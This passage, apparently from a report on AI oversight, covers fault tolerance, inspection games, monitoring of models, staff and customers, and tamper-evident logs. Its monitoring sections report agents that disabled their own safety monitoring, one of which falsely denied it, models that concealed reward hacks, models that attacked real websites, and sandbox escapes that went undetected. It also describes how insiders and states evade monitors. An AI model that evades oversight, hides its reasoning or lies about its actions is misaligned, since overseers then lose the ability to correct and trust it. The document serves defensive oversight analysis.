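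A third lieutenant solves the problem. The lieutenants tell each other what they heard, and each follows the majority. If one lieutenant lies about a loyal commander's order, the true order still has a two-to-one majority. If the commander is the traitor, the three loyal lieutenants all have the same set of reports and so make the same decision. Lamport and colleagues prove that withstanding f traitors takes at least 3f + 1 generals when messages are unsigned.

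This result assumes that every message arrives intact, that the receiver knows who sent it, and that the receiver notices if an expected message fails to come. In a computer network, noticing a missing message requires clocks that roughly agree and a limit on delays. If the generals can also sign their messages, they can cope with any number of traitors, because the lieutenants can compare orders and expose a commander who signed two conflicting ones. The table gives the requirements for each model.

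| What f faulty replicas may do | Limit on message delays? | Signed messages? | Replicas required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | No | No | 2f + 1 |
| Lie | Yes | No | 3f + 1 |
| Lie | Yes | Yes | f + 2 (with fewer there is nothing to agree on) |
| Lie | No | Yes | 3f + 1 |

The last row is from Castro and Liskov. With four replicas, one of which may send false replies, the system has to proceed after three replies because the fourth may never arrive. But the missing reply may be from an honest replica that is merely slow, in which case one of the three replies received could be false. The two honest replies would still outnumber it. With three replicas, the system would have to proceed after two replies, and if they disagreed, it could not tell which was false.

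Signatures therefore let a system use fewer replicas only while messages arrive on time. Castro and Liskov point out that delaying messages is generally easier than taking over a machine, so an overseer who relies on timely messages makes an assumption that an opponent can break fairly easily.

The opponent may also be able to choose f, the number of faulty replicas. The formulas give the number of faulty replicas a system can survive, not the number an opponent can control. Four replicas can withstand one faulty replica, but an administrator with the password to all four can corrupt them all. Castro and Liskov assume that replicas fail independently. To make this true under attack, they suggest giving each one different software, a different operating system, a different master password and a different administrator. Different software may help less than it seems to because different developers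 tend to make similar mistakes, according to a 2020 blog post on their paper with the same title, *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*.

Running several copies need not slow a system much. Castro and Liskov built a file system that could keep working when some replicas gave false answers, and it ran only 3 per cent slower than a standard one with no copies. Finding four administrators who do not answer to the same manager is probably harder than providing the extra computing. More copies also mean more places to steal from, and Castro and Liskov say that their method does not stop a faulty replica from leaking what it stores.

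Agreement also doesn't make an entry true. Lamport and colleagues note that if the source of the data is faulty, their method can only ensure that every processor uses the same value. If a firm feeds a false test result to four honest replicas, all four will record the same false result.

### Where the trust goes

Each of these repairs requires the overseer to trust someone new. An unpredictable sample depends on whoever draws the numbers, a signature depends on whoever guards the key, and a set of replicas depends on its administrators not colluding. A company could adopt all three repairs but give its head of IT control of the draw, the key and the replicas' passwords, and that one person would then be able to defeat all three.

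The overseer therefore has to ask the same question about the repair as about the original tool, and keep asking until the person it trusts is someone the chosen adversary cannot control. That person could be in another department if the adversary is an insider, but has to be outside the firm if the adversary is the firm itself. The overseer will always have to trust someone, and should at least be able to name that person.

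### Deterrence and false alarms

So far the opponent has been someone determined to cheat. Many potential cheats would hold back if the odds were bad enough, and a branch of game theory studies how bad they have to be. It grew out of arms control in the 1960s and now also covers auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance, according to the survey *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002). In these games, an operator decides whether and how to break the rules, and an inspector decides how to use limited resources. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) distinguishes these games from quality control, where nobody acts strategically.

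In the simplest case, the operator gains G from a violation that goes undetected and pays a penalty L if the inspector finds it. If the probability of detection is p, the operator loses on average by breaking the rules when pL is greater than (1 − p)G. If p is 5 per cent, as for the single false record, the penalty has to be more than 19 times the gain. The EU's AI Act caps fines for large providers of general-purpose models at 3 per cent of global turnover. With a 5 per cent chance of detection, even the maximum fine would deter only violations worth less than about 0.16 per cent of turnover, unless the firm also fears for its reputation.

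Avenhaus and Krieger add time to the problem. In one of their examples, which fits a year divided into quarters, a full inspection at the end of the year finds any violation. The inspector can make one extra visit at the end of the first, second or third quarter. If the operator knows the visit will come at mid-year, a violation that begins on 1 January or just after the visit lasts six months. The inspector's best strategy is to choose the first date with probability 1/3, the second with probability 1/2 and the third with probability 1/6. The best-timed violation then lasts five and a half months on average.

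Surprise gains the inspector only about two weeks here, because the year-end inspection catches everything anyway. In the sampling case, detection depended entirely on surprise, because nobody ever reads the other 950 records.

The operator in this game obeys the rules if the penalty exceeds the gain from five and a half months of violation. If the extra visit overlooks half of the violations in progress, the penalty must exceed the gain from eight months. The best probabilities for the visit are the same whether or not the penalty is large enough to deter, so the inspector can use them without knowing what the operator stands to gain, which outsiders can usually only guess. But the inspector still has to guess that figure to say whether the inspections deter anyone.

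Operators also differ in how much they stand to gain from a violation, so a detection probability that deters one may not deter another. Avenhaus and Krieger recall that IAEA administrators wanted a purely technical standard for states with different incentives. The statistician Carl Bennett replied that they were "looking for a technical solution of a political problem". A regulator that audits every AI company at the same rate would have the same difficulty.

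For sampling, the game gives nearly the same answer as the IAEA's planning formula. The IAEA manual compared the formula with the full solution of the game, in which the operator picks the best way to cheat and the inspector picks the best response. For a category of 12,000 uranium containers, the formula gave 470 checks and the game gave 479.

Inspectors can raise false alarms because their measurements are never exact, and an AI monitor that scores an agent's behaviour has the same weakness. According to Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the IAEA's technical advisers set four goals in 1977, for the amount of material, the detection time, the detection probability and the false-alarm probability. Medical researchers normally fix the false-alarm rate by convention, but Avenhaus and Krieger think inspectors cannot, because a false accusation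 can have serious consequences for both sides.

Avenhaus and Zamir, in *Game Theoretical Analysis of Material Accountancy*, divide the problem into two games. One determines the best statistical test, and the other determines how often the inspector raises false alarms and how often the operator cheats. The overseer of an AI system can likewise first find the monitor that catches the most violations at any given rate of false alarms, and then decide what rate is tolerable.

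False alarms also give the inspector a reason to be lenient. If the operator is certain to obey, every alarm is false, and the inspector would rather not raise any. The operator can work this out, and once the inspector relaxes, cheating becomes worthwhile again. The inspector can avoid this by announcing a policy and being bound by it, which game theorists call inspector leadership. Avenhaus and Krieger report that where false alarms are unavoidable, such a commitment can lead the operator to obey in cases where deciding afresh each time would not. Where the two sides' interests are exactly opposed, announcing the policy makes no difference, since the best random strategy works just as well when the opponent knows the probabilities. An overseer can therefore publish how often it will inspect and what will count as an alarm, as long as it keeps the result of each random draw secret.

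## Monitoring of models, staff and customers

Monitoring is the only one of the four tools meant to catch harm while it is happening. An AI company uses it on its models, customers and staff. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines an AI system's "monitorability" as how well people can tell, from its actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. An overseer could ask the same about a customer's account or an employee's login.

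### What a company watches

When a model works as an agent, the monitor can read its chain of thought, the commands it runs, the files it opens and the websites it contacts. Some developers also use probes, small programs that check a model's internal activations for telltale patterns. Taylor reports that simple probes are entering commercial use, while the more advanced methods are not ready for safety-critical work.

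The company sees customers' requests and the model's answers. It also knows how each customer pays, where they connect from, how much they use the model and whether other accounts behave the same way. It can record which staff log in to each system, copy large files or change security settings.

Companies tend to monitor in stages because reading everything closely would be too expensive. A small, cheap classifier scores each request or action. If the score is above a threshold, a more capable model reads the whole session. The worst cases go to a person, who can halt the agent, suspend the account or dismiss the alert. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), developers now typically have one leading AI model check another in this way, alongside ordinary network security.

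Some monitors act before any human review. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for models trying to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. It stops the command from running, ends the task and alerts a human.

### Coverage, false alarms and delay

A company can truthfully report that its monitor catches 90 per cent of the harmful actions it reads, yet stop only about half of all harmful actions. This happens if the monitor reads 80 per cent of sessions and engineers respond correctly to 70 per cent of its alerts. Coverage, the share of sessions the monitor reads, is often the hardest of the three figures for an outsider to obtain. The figure should include internal use and testing as well as the public product, because developers use their most capable models internally before anyone else can.

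False alarms are a problem because the behaviour that monitors look for is rare. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of tests on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the company's monitors found the model getting around a restriction in fewer than 0.01 per cent of its responses and transferring data without authorisation in fewer than 0.0002 per cent.

Suppose the true rates equal those limits, and a monitor catches 90 per cent of real cases but flags one harmless response in a thousand. In ten million responses, it would catch 900 of the 1,000 circumventions and 18 of the 20 data transfers. It would also raise about 10,000 false alarms, so someone looking for the data transfers would have to read more than 500 false alarms for each transfer they found.

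A second stage, in which a more careful model checks the alarms, helps a good deal. If it dismisses 99 per cent of the false alarms and keeps 90 per cent of the real ones, reviewers are left with about 100 false alarms, 810 circumventions and 16 data transfers. However, the two stages together catch only 81 per cent of the real cases, compared with 90 per cent for the first stage alone. Anthropic's rates count only what its monitors found, so the true rates may be higher.

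AI models produce too much text for people to read more than a tiny fraction of it. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts of its models' work for cases where a model had reached the open internet during a test, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. If a monitor wrongly flagged one in a thousand of those, and a person spent five minutes on each flagged transcript, the review would take 20 people a year.

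Delayed detection matters most when nobody can undo the harm. A monitor that blocks actions has to decide immediately, with little context, and each false alarm interrupts legitimate work. The company will therefore want a higher threshold for blocking than for later review, so it will discover some harmful actions only after they have happened. An overseer should ask for separate detection rates for blocking and later review, since only the blocking rate measures how much harm the monitor prevents.

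### When nobody means any harm

In October 2026, Google described how a training mistake can stop a monitor from detecting misbehaviour. Developers train models by rewarding good results, but models sometimes earn the reward without doing the task, for example by changing a test so that broken code passes. Developers penalise this behaviour, which is called reward hacking. In one small training run, which was not part of any production model, the penalty also applied to the model's chain of thought.

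Over that run, the model used words associated with hacking 61 per cent less often, but features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26 per cent more common. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 per cent to 36.4 per cent. These figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

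If the number of shortcuts rose by 26 per cent, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. The number that the model mentioned fell from about 89 to 80, while the number it did not mention rose from 11 to 46. A safety team that relied on the chain of thought would have seen a small fall in shortcuts when the total had risen.

This was a single small run, and the solution features are only a sign of hacking. But Google compared it with a similar run where the penalty could not reach the chain of thought, and there the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before. Google treats this as evidence that penalising the reasoning made the model mention its hacks less.

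Taylor advises developers to keep the most informative and fragile sources of evidence out of training, so that they remain an independent check. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading developers, agrees that the chain of thought is a fragile source but allows for exceptions. Process supervision, which rewards a model for good reasoning steps as well as good answers, may make the model safer, but it can require training on the chain of thought. The forum thinks future research could show that such training is worth some loss of monitorability. A developer who trains on the chain of thought should stop counting it as independent evidence.

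Other mistakes concern what a model can access. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes models that had taken actions on real websites. One of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, submitted a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, and Anthropic considered the overall impact of the incidents minimal. The police called the two months it took to detect and report the tip "unacceptable".

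They had a point, since false information about a murder could have sent detectives after an innocent person long before Anthropic noticed. Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This does more than faster detection would, because it removes the opportunity for such incidents during those evaluations.

The four models found in the 481 million transcripts had reached the internet through a similar mistake. Anthropic had told them that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfigured environment gave them access. The Next Web reports that one model uploaded a malicious package to a public software library and another attacked a real company's website in four runs. The same outside partner had built all four evaluations. Because the tests were meant to measure hacking ability, the models ran without the safeguards Anthropic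 puts on its public products.

Overseers make these mistakes too. In August 2026 AISI reported that agents in one of its own hacking evaluations had taken sustained action against real people. AISI had given the agents internet access to match the tools a real attacker would have. It paused its riskiest evaluations. It also tightened the controls on internet access, began monitoring evaluations as they run and reconsidered their design, as *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains. It resumed most of its evaluations around the end of September.

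Published practice offers fairly ordinary remedies for honest error: monitoring tests as closely as products, limiting what a model can reach, and checking that the alarms work. Airports test their screeners by inserting pictures of fake weapons into X-ray images of real luggage. A monitor that has raised no alarm for a month needs the same kind of check.

### Agents that weaken their own monitoring

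On 20 October 2026 OpenAI described two recent cases in which its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. ABC News reported the cases in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. OpenAI thought the cause could be "benign" over-persistence, in which an agent keeps removing obstacles to its task, including the monitoring, but said it had no satisfying explanation.

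These cases fall between error and intent. Anthropic looked for signs of intent in its own models' attacks on real systems and found that the models had always kept to the exercise they were given, had sometimes tried to stop the task, and had never tried to conceal what they had done. A model that hides nothing is fairly easy to catch through monitoring, but the attacks still raise doubts about the models' judgement. When Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the target was real, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, although it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm.

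The false denial in OpenAI's case is more troubling than the weakened monitoring, because an investigator would normally start by asking the agent what happened. Researchers have produced similar behaviour in simulations. In a study on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, agents altered records, hid a code change and mislabelled transcripts. Developers can use such cases to measure how often a model behaves this way in simulations, but not how often it does so in real work.

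If an agent can switch off its monitor, the monitoring depends on the agent's good behaviour, which is what the monitor was supposed to check. The standard remedy in security engineering is separate administration, in which the agent's account has no power over the monitoring system and only people who do not depend on the agent's work can change that system's settings. This works equally well against a confused agent and a deceptive one, so an overseer doesn't have to settle what the agent intended before fixing the problem.

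Monitoring does not help if the agent can act harmfully in full view of a working monitor. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) used AISI's tests of new models to track the properties that monitors depend on. Many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected. The Chinese news site ifeng reports the main results in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

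One experiment measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing down any steps. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from about six minutes for earlier models. A model that can reason this much without writing could also work out a fairly complicated harmful plan without leaving any of it in the chain of thought.

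In another experiment, AISI told models to leave certain content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones but still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only under explicit instructions, so it doesn't know how often models do it without being told to.

The researchers also had models try to escape from a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach, while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45 per cent of attempts by Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards off, but it still refused to try in 64 per cent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about one in six of all runs.

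The right figure depends on the threat. For honest error, one in six is the better estimate, because a refusal protects the company. For an insider who gives the model its instructions, 45 per cent is closer, because the insider can keep asking until the model agrees. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions, so a stronger sandbox also makes the monitor more effective.

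OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026) concludes that models will keep getting harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more intelligent. It studied the same two abilities, reasoning without writing the reasoning down and controlling what gets written. Better basic training and some design changes improved the first, while reinforcement learning (training by reward) and training on text from other models could increase the second. The paper calls both abilities imperfect measures of monitorability.

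Developers can also miss the change when it happens. Cheng points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was unusually able to control its chain of thought, but that nobody knew this at its release because the test for it did not exist yet. A guarantee based on the chain of thought therefore needs new measurements for each new model, and should lapse if nobody has made them.

### Insiders who can change the rules

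An employee may be able to avoid a monitor without deceiving it. Staff legitimately set thresholds, exempt accounts and close harmless alerts every day. If someone does these tasks dishonestly, the monitor still runs normally but shows nothing wrong, and a manager can't distinguish this from a month in which there was nothing to report.

The detection rate that the company measured before deployment does not measure the chance of catching an insider who has since changed the monitoring rules, because it applied only to the original rules. The overseer should therefore find out who can change the rules, who can dismiss an alert, and whether anyone else hears about it when they do.

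The US standards agency, NIST, has long advised separating these powers. Its *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) recommends that the people who administer access to a system should not also administer its audit functions, because they could otherwise interfere with audits of their own actions. At an AI company, this would mean that the engineers who run the models cannot edit the monitor's rules, and that any change to the rules alerts a different team. The separation is harder to get round if the most sensitive changes require two people and administrators cannot erase the records.

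Separation works only if the second team has the time and authority to object. If both teams report to an executive who wants a model released quickly, separation protects the company against a dishonest engineer but not against the executive. In a small company, the same few people may have to do both jobs, and it is better for the overseer to know this than to see a chart that lists the jobs separately.

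Monitoring people also causes problems that monitoring software does not. If a company with 5,000 employees flags 1 per cent of them each month, it puts 50 people under suspicion, nearly all of them innocent. Reviewers may become reluctant to pursue alerts about colleagues, particularly senior ones. A system that detects who copies safety documents would also detect an employee collecting evidence for a regulator. California protects such employees from retaliation, but the protection is less useful if their employer can identify and discourage them before they report. A regulator that asks for stricter staff monitoring should also ask who can search the results.

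### Firms as customers, and firms that own the monitor

The best public evidence on well-resourced firms concerns distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. It is an ordinary technique when a developer uses its own models or has permission. In September 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models without permission. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls the advisory the US government's most detailed public account of the practice.

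According to the agencies, the six companies extracted billions of tokens in millions of requests, starting by late 2024. They used versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The average request therefore yielded very roughly a thousand tokens, or a page or two of text. A request of that size would not look suspicious, and its content may well be an ordinary question about mathematics or programming. The violation lies in how much the customer extracts in total and what they do with it.

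The agencies say that the companies spread their activity over several providers, platforms and routes so that it would not be visible at any single point. The companies also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and went through resellers that hide who the user is. A million requests from one account would stand out, but spread over a thousand accounts for a year, they come to fewer than three per account per day.

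The monitor's guarantee depends on each customer having only one account, but a firm with money can open many. The monitor can partly address this by looking for accounts that behave alike, share a payment method or are used to ask related questions. This causes false alarms, because students on the same course and employees of the same company also ask related questions.

Identity checks help by making each extra account more expensive. They are weaker when the customer comes through a reseller, because the AI company then depends on someone else's checks. An overseer should ask what share of a company's traffic comes from customers it has identified itself.

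No single developer can see all of a campaign that uses four developers' models, so the companies also need to share information. The Frontier Model Forum has stressed the need to keep channels between companies open, and testified that for this reason it would not lobby for particular policies. It also warned that distillation makes the hacking abilities of today's models more dangerous to critical infrastructure. Companies have reasons to withhold information, including customers' privacy, competition law and reluctance to tell a rival about a breach.

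Banks have dealt with a similar problem for longer than AI companies have. American banks must verify their customers' identities, and a 2001 law protects them from liability when they share suspicions of money laundering with each other. They must also arrange independent tests of their anti-laundering programmes, though a bank's own staff may do the testing if they are independent of the programme. A regulator might want more independent testers for an AI company.

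In the distillation cases, the AI company was the victim, so it had a strong reason to make its monitoring work. The incentive is reversed when a regulator relies on that monitoring to learn how the company's own models behave. The company decides which sessions the monitor reads, where to set the alert threshold and how many reviewers to employ, and it can use any of these choices to keep the number of alarms low without falsifying anything, so a quarter with no serious alerts may mean that the models behaved well or that the threshold was high.

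An independent reviewer can tell the two apart if they see more than the alerts. They can measure the detection rate by inserting test cases of their own choosing, and judge whether staff dismiss too many alerts by reading a random sample of the dismissed ones. Neither check will find activity that the company has kept outside the monitored systems. To detect that, the reviewer needs an independent measure of total activity, such as how much computing the company used.

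### States as customers and as intruders

A state can use a monitored model like any other customer. In November 2025 Anthropic reported, in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, that a group it called Chinese and state-sponsored had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The group broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and people stepped in at only a few decision points in each operation.

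The operators had presented the work to Claude as legitimate security testing and divided it into small tasks that each looked harmless. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September, investigated for about ten days, banned the accounts as it found them and notified the victims. Its monitoring therefore detected the operation, but only after some of the break-ins had succeeded. Outside security researchers complained that the report gave them few technical details to check, so the public account depends largely on Anthropic's own statements.

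Like distillation, the campaign consisted of pieces that each looked innocent but were harmful together. Identity checks do little to stop a government, which issues passports and can register companies. A state can also avoid the monitoring altogether by switching to an open-weight model. Monitoring customers can therefore make misuse harder for a state and sometimes expose an operation, but an overseer should not treat the absence of alerts as evidence that no state is misusing AI.

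A state may also attack the monitoring system itself. *The Athens Affair* (2007), by Vassilis Prevelakis and Diomidis Spinellis, reconstructs the classic example. Modern telephone exchanges include a function that lets police with legal authority listen to a suspect's calls. In 2004 and early 2005, intruders planted software in Vodafone Greece's exchanges that turned this function on for about 100 phones, including the prime minister's. Prevelakis and Spinellis could not say who was responsible, but the choice of targets suggests an intelligence service.

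Vodafone had the interception function in its exchanges but had not bought the separate system that operators use to manage and track wiretaps, so the intruders could listen without creating the usual record. The company found out only because some text messages failed to arrive and its equipment supplier investigated. Vodafone then quickly removed the intruders' software, which probably warned them and made them harder to find.

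An AI company's monitor would be an attractive target for similar reasons. It reads customers' code and business plans as well as the company's own research, so whoever controls it can read them too. Better coverage makes the monitor more useful to an intruder as well as to the overseer. An intruder could also learn which behaviour sets off an alarm.

The risk has not gone away since Athens. In 2025 CISA and its US and foreign partners warned that Chinese state-sponsored hackers were running a sustained campaign to gain long-term access to critical infrastructure networks around the world. An intruder who stays for years has time to find the monitoring system and learn how it works.

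Published security practices solve part of the problem. A company can run the monitor on a separate network with its own administrators, keep only the monitored data that investigators will need, and have a different team check who uses the monitor and for what purpose. Vodafone lacked the last of these safeguards. All three are harder to maintain against the company's own government.

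## Logs that must survive the people who keep them

When a monitor misses something or somebody has switched it off, the log may be the only evidence left. An overseer who relies on it usually wants to be sure of four things: nobody has changed an entry, nobody has removed one, every event that belongs in the log was recorded, and each entry is true. The phrase "tamper-proof log" tends to obscure the differences between them.

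In a log of 900 safety tests on a new model, an engineer could change a failed test to a pass or delete it. A manager could run a test on a machine that does not write to the log, or the testing software could record a pass for a test that never finished. Cryptography can expose the changed and deleted entries, but not the unlogged test or the false pass, because in those two cases nobody has altered the log since it was written.

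### Making a plain log tamper-evident

A program that can add to a plain text log can often rewrite it too. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that most AI agents keep this kind of log, which a malicious add-on can overwrite.

The usual first improvement is a hash chain. A hash is a cryptographic fingerprint, typically 32 bytes long, of a piece of data. Changing the data changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find other data with the same hash. In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If an administrator changes entry 400, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 401. The administrator can update entry 401 to match, but that changes its hash too, so they have to recalculate every later entry as well.

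A computer can do that for a million entries in about a minute, so here too the protection comes from a copy held elsewhere. If the overseer saved the latest hash last night, the administrator cannot produce a different history that ends in the same hash. Entries written since then are not protected.

To check one old entry against the saved hash, the overseer would need every entry that came after it. A Merkle tree removes this need. With four entries, the computer calculates a hash for each, a, b, c and d. It then hashes them in pairs and hashes the two results together:

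root = H(H(a, b), H(c, d)).

To prove that the third entry is in the log, the company hands over the entry, d and H(a, b). The overseer calculates c from the entry, combines it with d and then with H(a, b), and checks whether the result matches the root they saved. Each round of pairing halves the number of hashes, so a million entries take 20 rounds, and the proof for any entry is 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. The overseer never sees the other 999,999 entries, which matters if they contain customers' data. A similar list of hashes proves that today's tree contains all of yesterday's.

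Some logs also protect each entry with a secret key, and an intruder who steals the key could forge old entries as well as new ones. To protect the old entries, the logging program replaces the key after every entry. It calculates the next key as the hash of the current one, then erases the current one. An intruder who breaks in at entry 5,000 finds only key 5,000, and can work out key 5,001 but not key 4,999, because nobody can run a hash backwards. The overseer keeps the first key somewhere safe and can recalculate all the others from it to check the log.

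The intruder can still delete the last 300 entries written before the break-in but cannot forge replacements, because the keys for those entries no longer exist. Any entry written after the break-in may be false. Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey described this limit in 1999, and Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner accept it for the logs of AI agents in *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026). Replacing keys also does little against the company itself, which could have copied the first key before the log began.

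A company that controls the whole log could recalculate it from the beginning, or keep two versions and show one to the regulator and the other to a court. Witnesses, who are outsiders holding copies of the log's latest root, make this harder. When the company sends a new root, a witness can demand proof that the new tree contains the old one. Witnesses can also compare roots to check that they all have the same version. The root reveals nothing about the entries, so a company can use a witness it would never trust with the log.

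Bindschaedler and colleagues built an agent log from a hash chain, Merkle trees and an outside record on a public blockchain (a shared ledger that no single company controls). They then tampered with a log of 10,000 simulated events in ten places.

| Tampering | Plain log | Hash chain | Merkle trees added | Outside record added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing an entry | 0% detected | 90% | 100% | 100% |
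| Deleting an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swapping entries | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Keeping two versions | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The hash chain missed changes to the final entry, because no later entry held its hash. The middle columns overstate how well those two checks work, because the simulated tamperer evidently did not recalculate the later hashes. An administrator who did would pass both checks, and only the outside record would expose the change.

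These protections need little storage or time, and they can be cheap. The full system used 512 bytes and about 48 millionths of a second per event, compared with 272 bytes for the plain log. Sending a root to the blockchain after every 100 events would cost an estimated $2.30 per 100,000 events on a low-cost network, or $6,885 on the main Ethereum network. For an agent that takes one action a second, this schedule leaves at most about the last 100 seconds unprotected.

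### DigiNotar's lost records

DigiNotar was a Dutch company that issued certificates, the signed statements that browsers use to check who runs a website. Someone with a false certificate for google.com can pose as Google and read what visitors send. An intruder got into DigiNotar's web servers on 17 June 2011, reached the network that held the certificate servers on 1 July and issued the first false certificate on 10 July, according to *Black Tulip* (2012), the report by Fox-IT, the security firm that investigated.

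DigiNotar discovered this on 19 July, when staff repaired an automatic test that compared the certificates on its servers with its back-office records. The two did not match. DigiNotar revoked the false certificates it knew about and believed by the end of July that it had contained the break-in, but it had missed a false certificate for Google. In August somebody used that certificate to intercept traffic on a large scale, almost entirely in Iran. On 28 August a Gmail user there posted on a Google help forum about a warning from the Chrome browser, which makes extra checks on Google's own certificates. By then about 300,000 internet addresses had encountered the false certificate.

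The intruder had taken over all eight of DigiNotar's certificate servers, and the company generally kept the logs on the same machines. Fox-IT's investigators found evidence of tampering in the logs, so they could treat suspicious entries as clues but could not conclude anything from a lack of them. They counted 531 false certificates and could not rule out others, because some servers held serial numbers that matched no known certificate.

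Nobody could tell which of DigiNotar's certificates were still genuine, so browser makers and the Dutch government stopped trusting all of them. The company was bankrupt by 20 September. Laurie's *Certificate Transparency* reports that this loss of trust also prevented people in the Netherlands from buying and selling cars or clearing customs electronically. With a log that the intruder could not reach, DigiNotar might have been able to revoke only the false certificates.

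Two records outside the certificate servers, one in the back office and one built into Chrome, eventually exposed the intruder. They worked without a hash chain because someone could compare them with what the servers had issued, although the back-office comparison did nothing while the test was broken.

### A log that nobody has to trust

Certificate Transparency, which Laurie helped develop at Google, makes that comparison routine. A company that issues a certificate sends it to a public log, which returns a signed promise to add it within a fixed time. The website sends the promise to each visitor's browser, which blocks the connection if there isn't one. Website owners watch the logs for certificates they didn't order. Google launched its first log in March 2013, according to the project's timeline, and browsers including Chrome and Safari now help enforce the system.

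Each log is a Merkle tree. If a log's operator promises to include a certificate and then fails to, anyone who holds the promise can prove it. Laurie therefore describes the log as a third party that nobody has to trust.

The system also comes close to a complete record, which hashes alone cannot provide, because browsers that check the logs reject any certificate an issuer has kept out of them. The logs can still contain false entries. A false certificate for google.com goes into the log like any other, and every hash is correct, but Google can recognise it because Google knows which certificates it ordered. IETF's *Certificate Transparency*, the 2013 internet standard for the system, likewise says that the logs don't prevent false certificates but let the people affected find them.

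Finding wrongly issued certificates takes time and attention. Laurie expected logs to be allowed at least some hours, and possibly a couple of days, to publish a certificate, because each log has to synchronise copies in several places. A log colluding with an attacker would presumably use all of that time. Google planned to require at least two logs for each certificate, and five for those that last more than 39 months, so that an attacker would have to control all of them as well as the issuer. Laurie also warns that logs "may as well not exist" if they grow too large for anyone to watch.

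An AI company could adopt the rule that unlogged actions don't work. Its release system could refuse to put a model into service unless the log contained the test results and approvals. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) recommends something close to this: several people approve each release, a log records who approved it and what testing took place, and an independent check confirms that the released model is the approved one. It is harder to find anyone to fill Google's role, because although a customer could recognise a false record of their own session, usually nobody outside the company knows how an internal safety test really went.

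### Who had the logs at Microsoft

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government read email at 22 organisations and in 503 related personal accounts worldwide. They took about 60,000 messages from the US State Department alone. They had obtained a key that Microsoft created in 2016 to sign the digital passes that let people into their accounts, so they could forge those passes. The key was meant for consumer accounts, but a separate flaw let it open government and company mailboxes too. The *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of government and industry experts, examined how this happened and who was able to notice it.

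The State Department was the first victim to notice the intrusion, when an alert its staff had named "Big Yellow Taxi" went off several times on 16 June. The alert used a log of mailbox access that Microsoft supplied only with a premium licence. Few, if any, of the other victims had bought a similar licence. The licence alone would not have been enough, because the log was so large that few organisations analysed it in detail. The State Department had spent three years learning what unusual access looked like, and its staff investigated even though the same alert had raised false alarms before.

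US government investigators reproduced the hackers' method and concluded that nobody could have read the mail this way without leaving entries in that log. Customers who had the log therefore had a complete record of these events, but the Commerce Department did not have it. Microsoft first told the department that the hackers had taken data on 21 June, then produced records showing first access on 6 June. It switched on the detailed log, but only for future activity, because it had never collected the earlier entries. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had the same problem with British victims and could not verify what Microsoft told it about earlier activity.

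Microsoft's own records had a worse gap. The company investigated 46 theories of how the hackers got the key, but it still did not know how or when they got it when the Board finished its review. In September 2023 it published a post saying that the hackers had probably used an engineer's account to reach a file where a crash had left the key. It soon realised that it had not found any such file, but it did not correct the post until March 2024, after repeated questions from the Board. Customers had no records of their own to check the explanation against.

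The key still worked in 2023, although Microsoft had planned to retire it in March 2021. Microsoft stopped replacing such keys by hand that year after the process caused a major outage, and it had no alert for keys that were too old.

The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended that cloud companies log all access to customers' business data, including their own access, and give customers those logs for free. The companies should keep the logs for at least six months. They should keep records of access to signing keys for as long as the key is in use and at least two years longer, and ten years may be appropriate for some valuable logs. The Board heard that the break-in might have begun before the published date of 15 May, because Microsoft's standard retention period was 30 days and earlier logs might not have survived.

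The Board also recommended that companies keep a list of every pass they issue and reject any pass not on it, as Google does where it can. DigiNotar made the same comparison with its back-office records, but this check happens before the intruder gets in.
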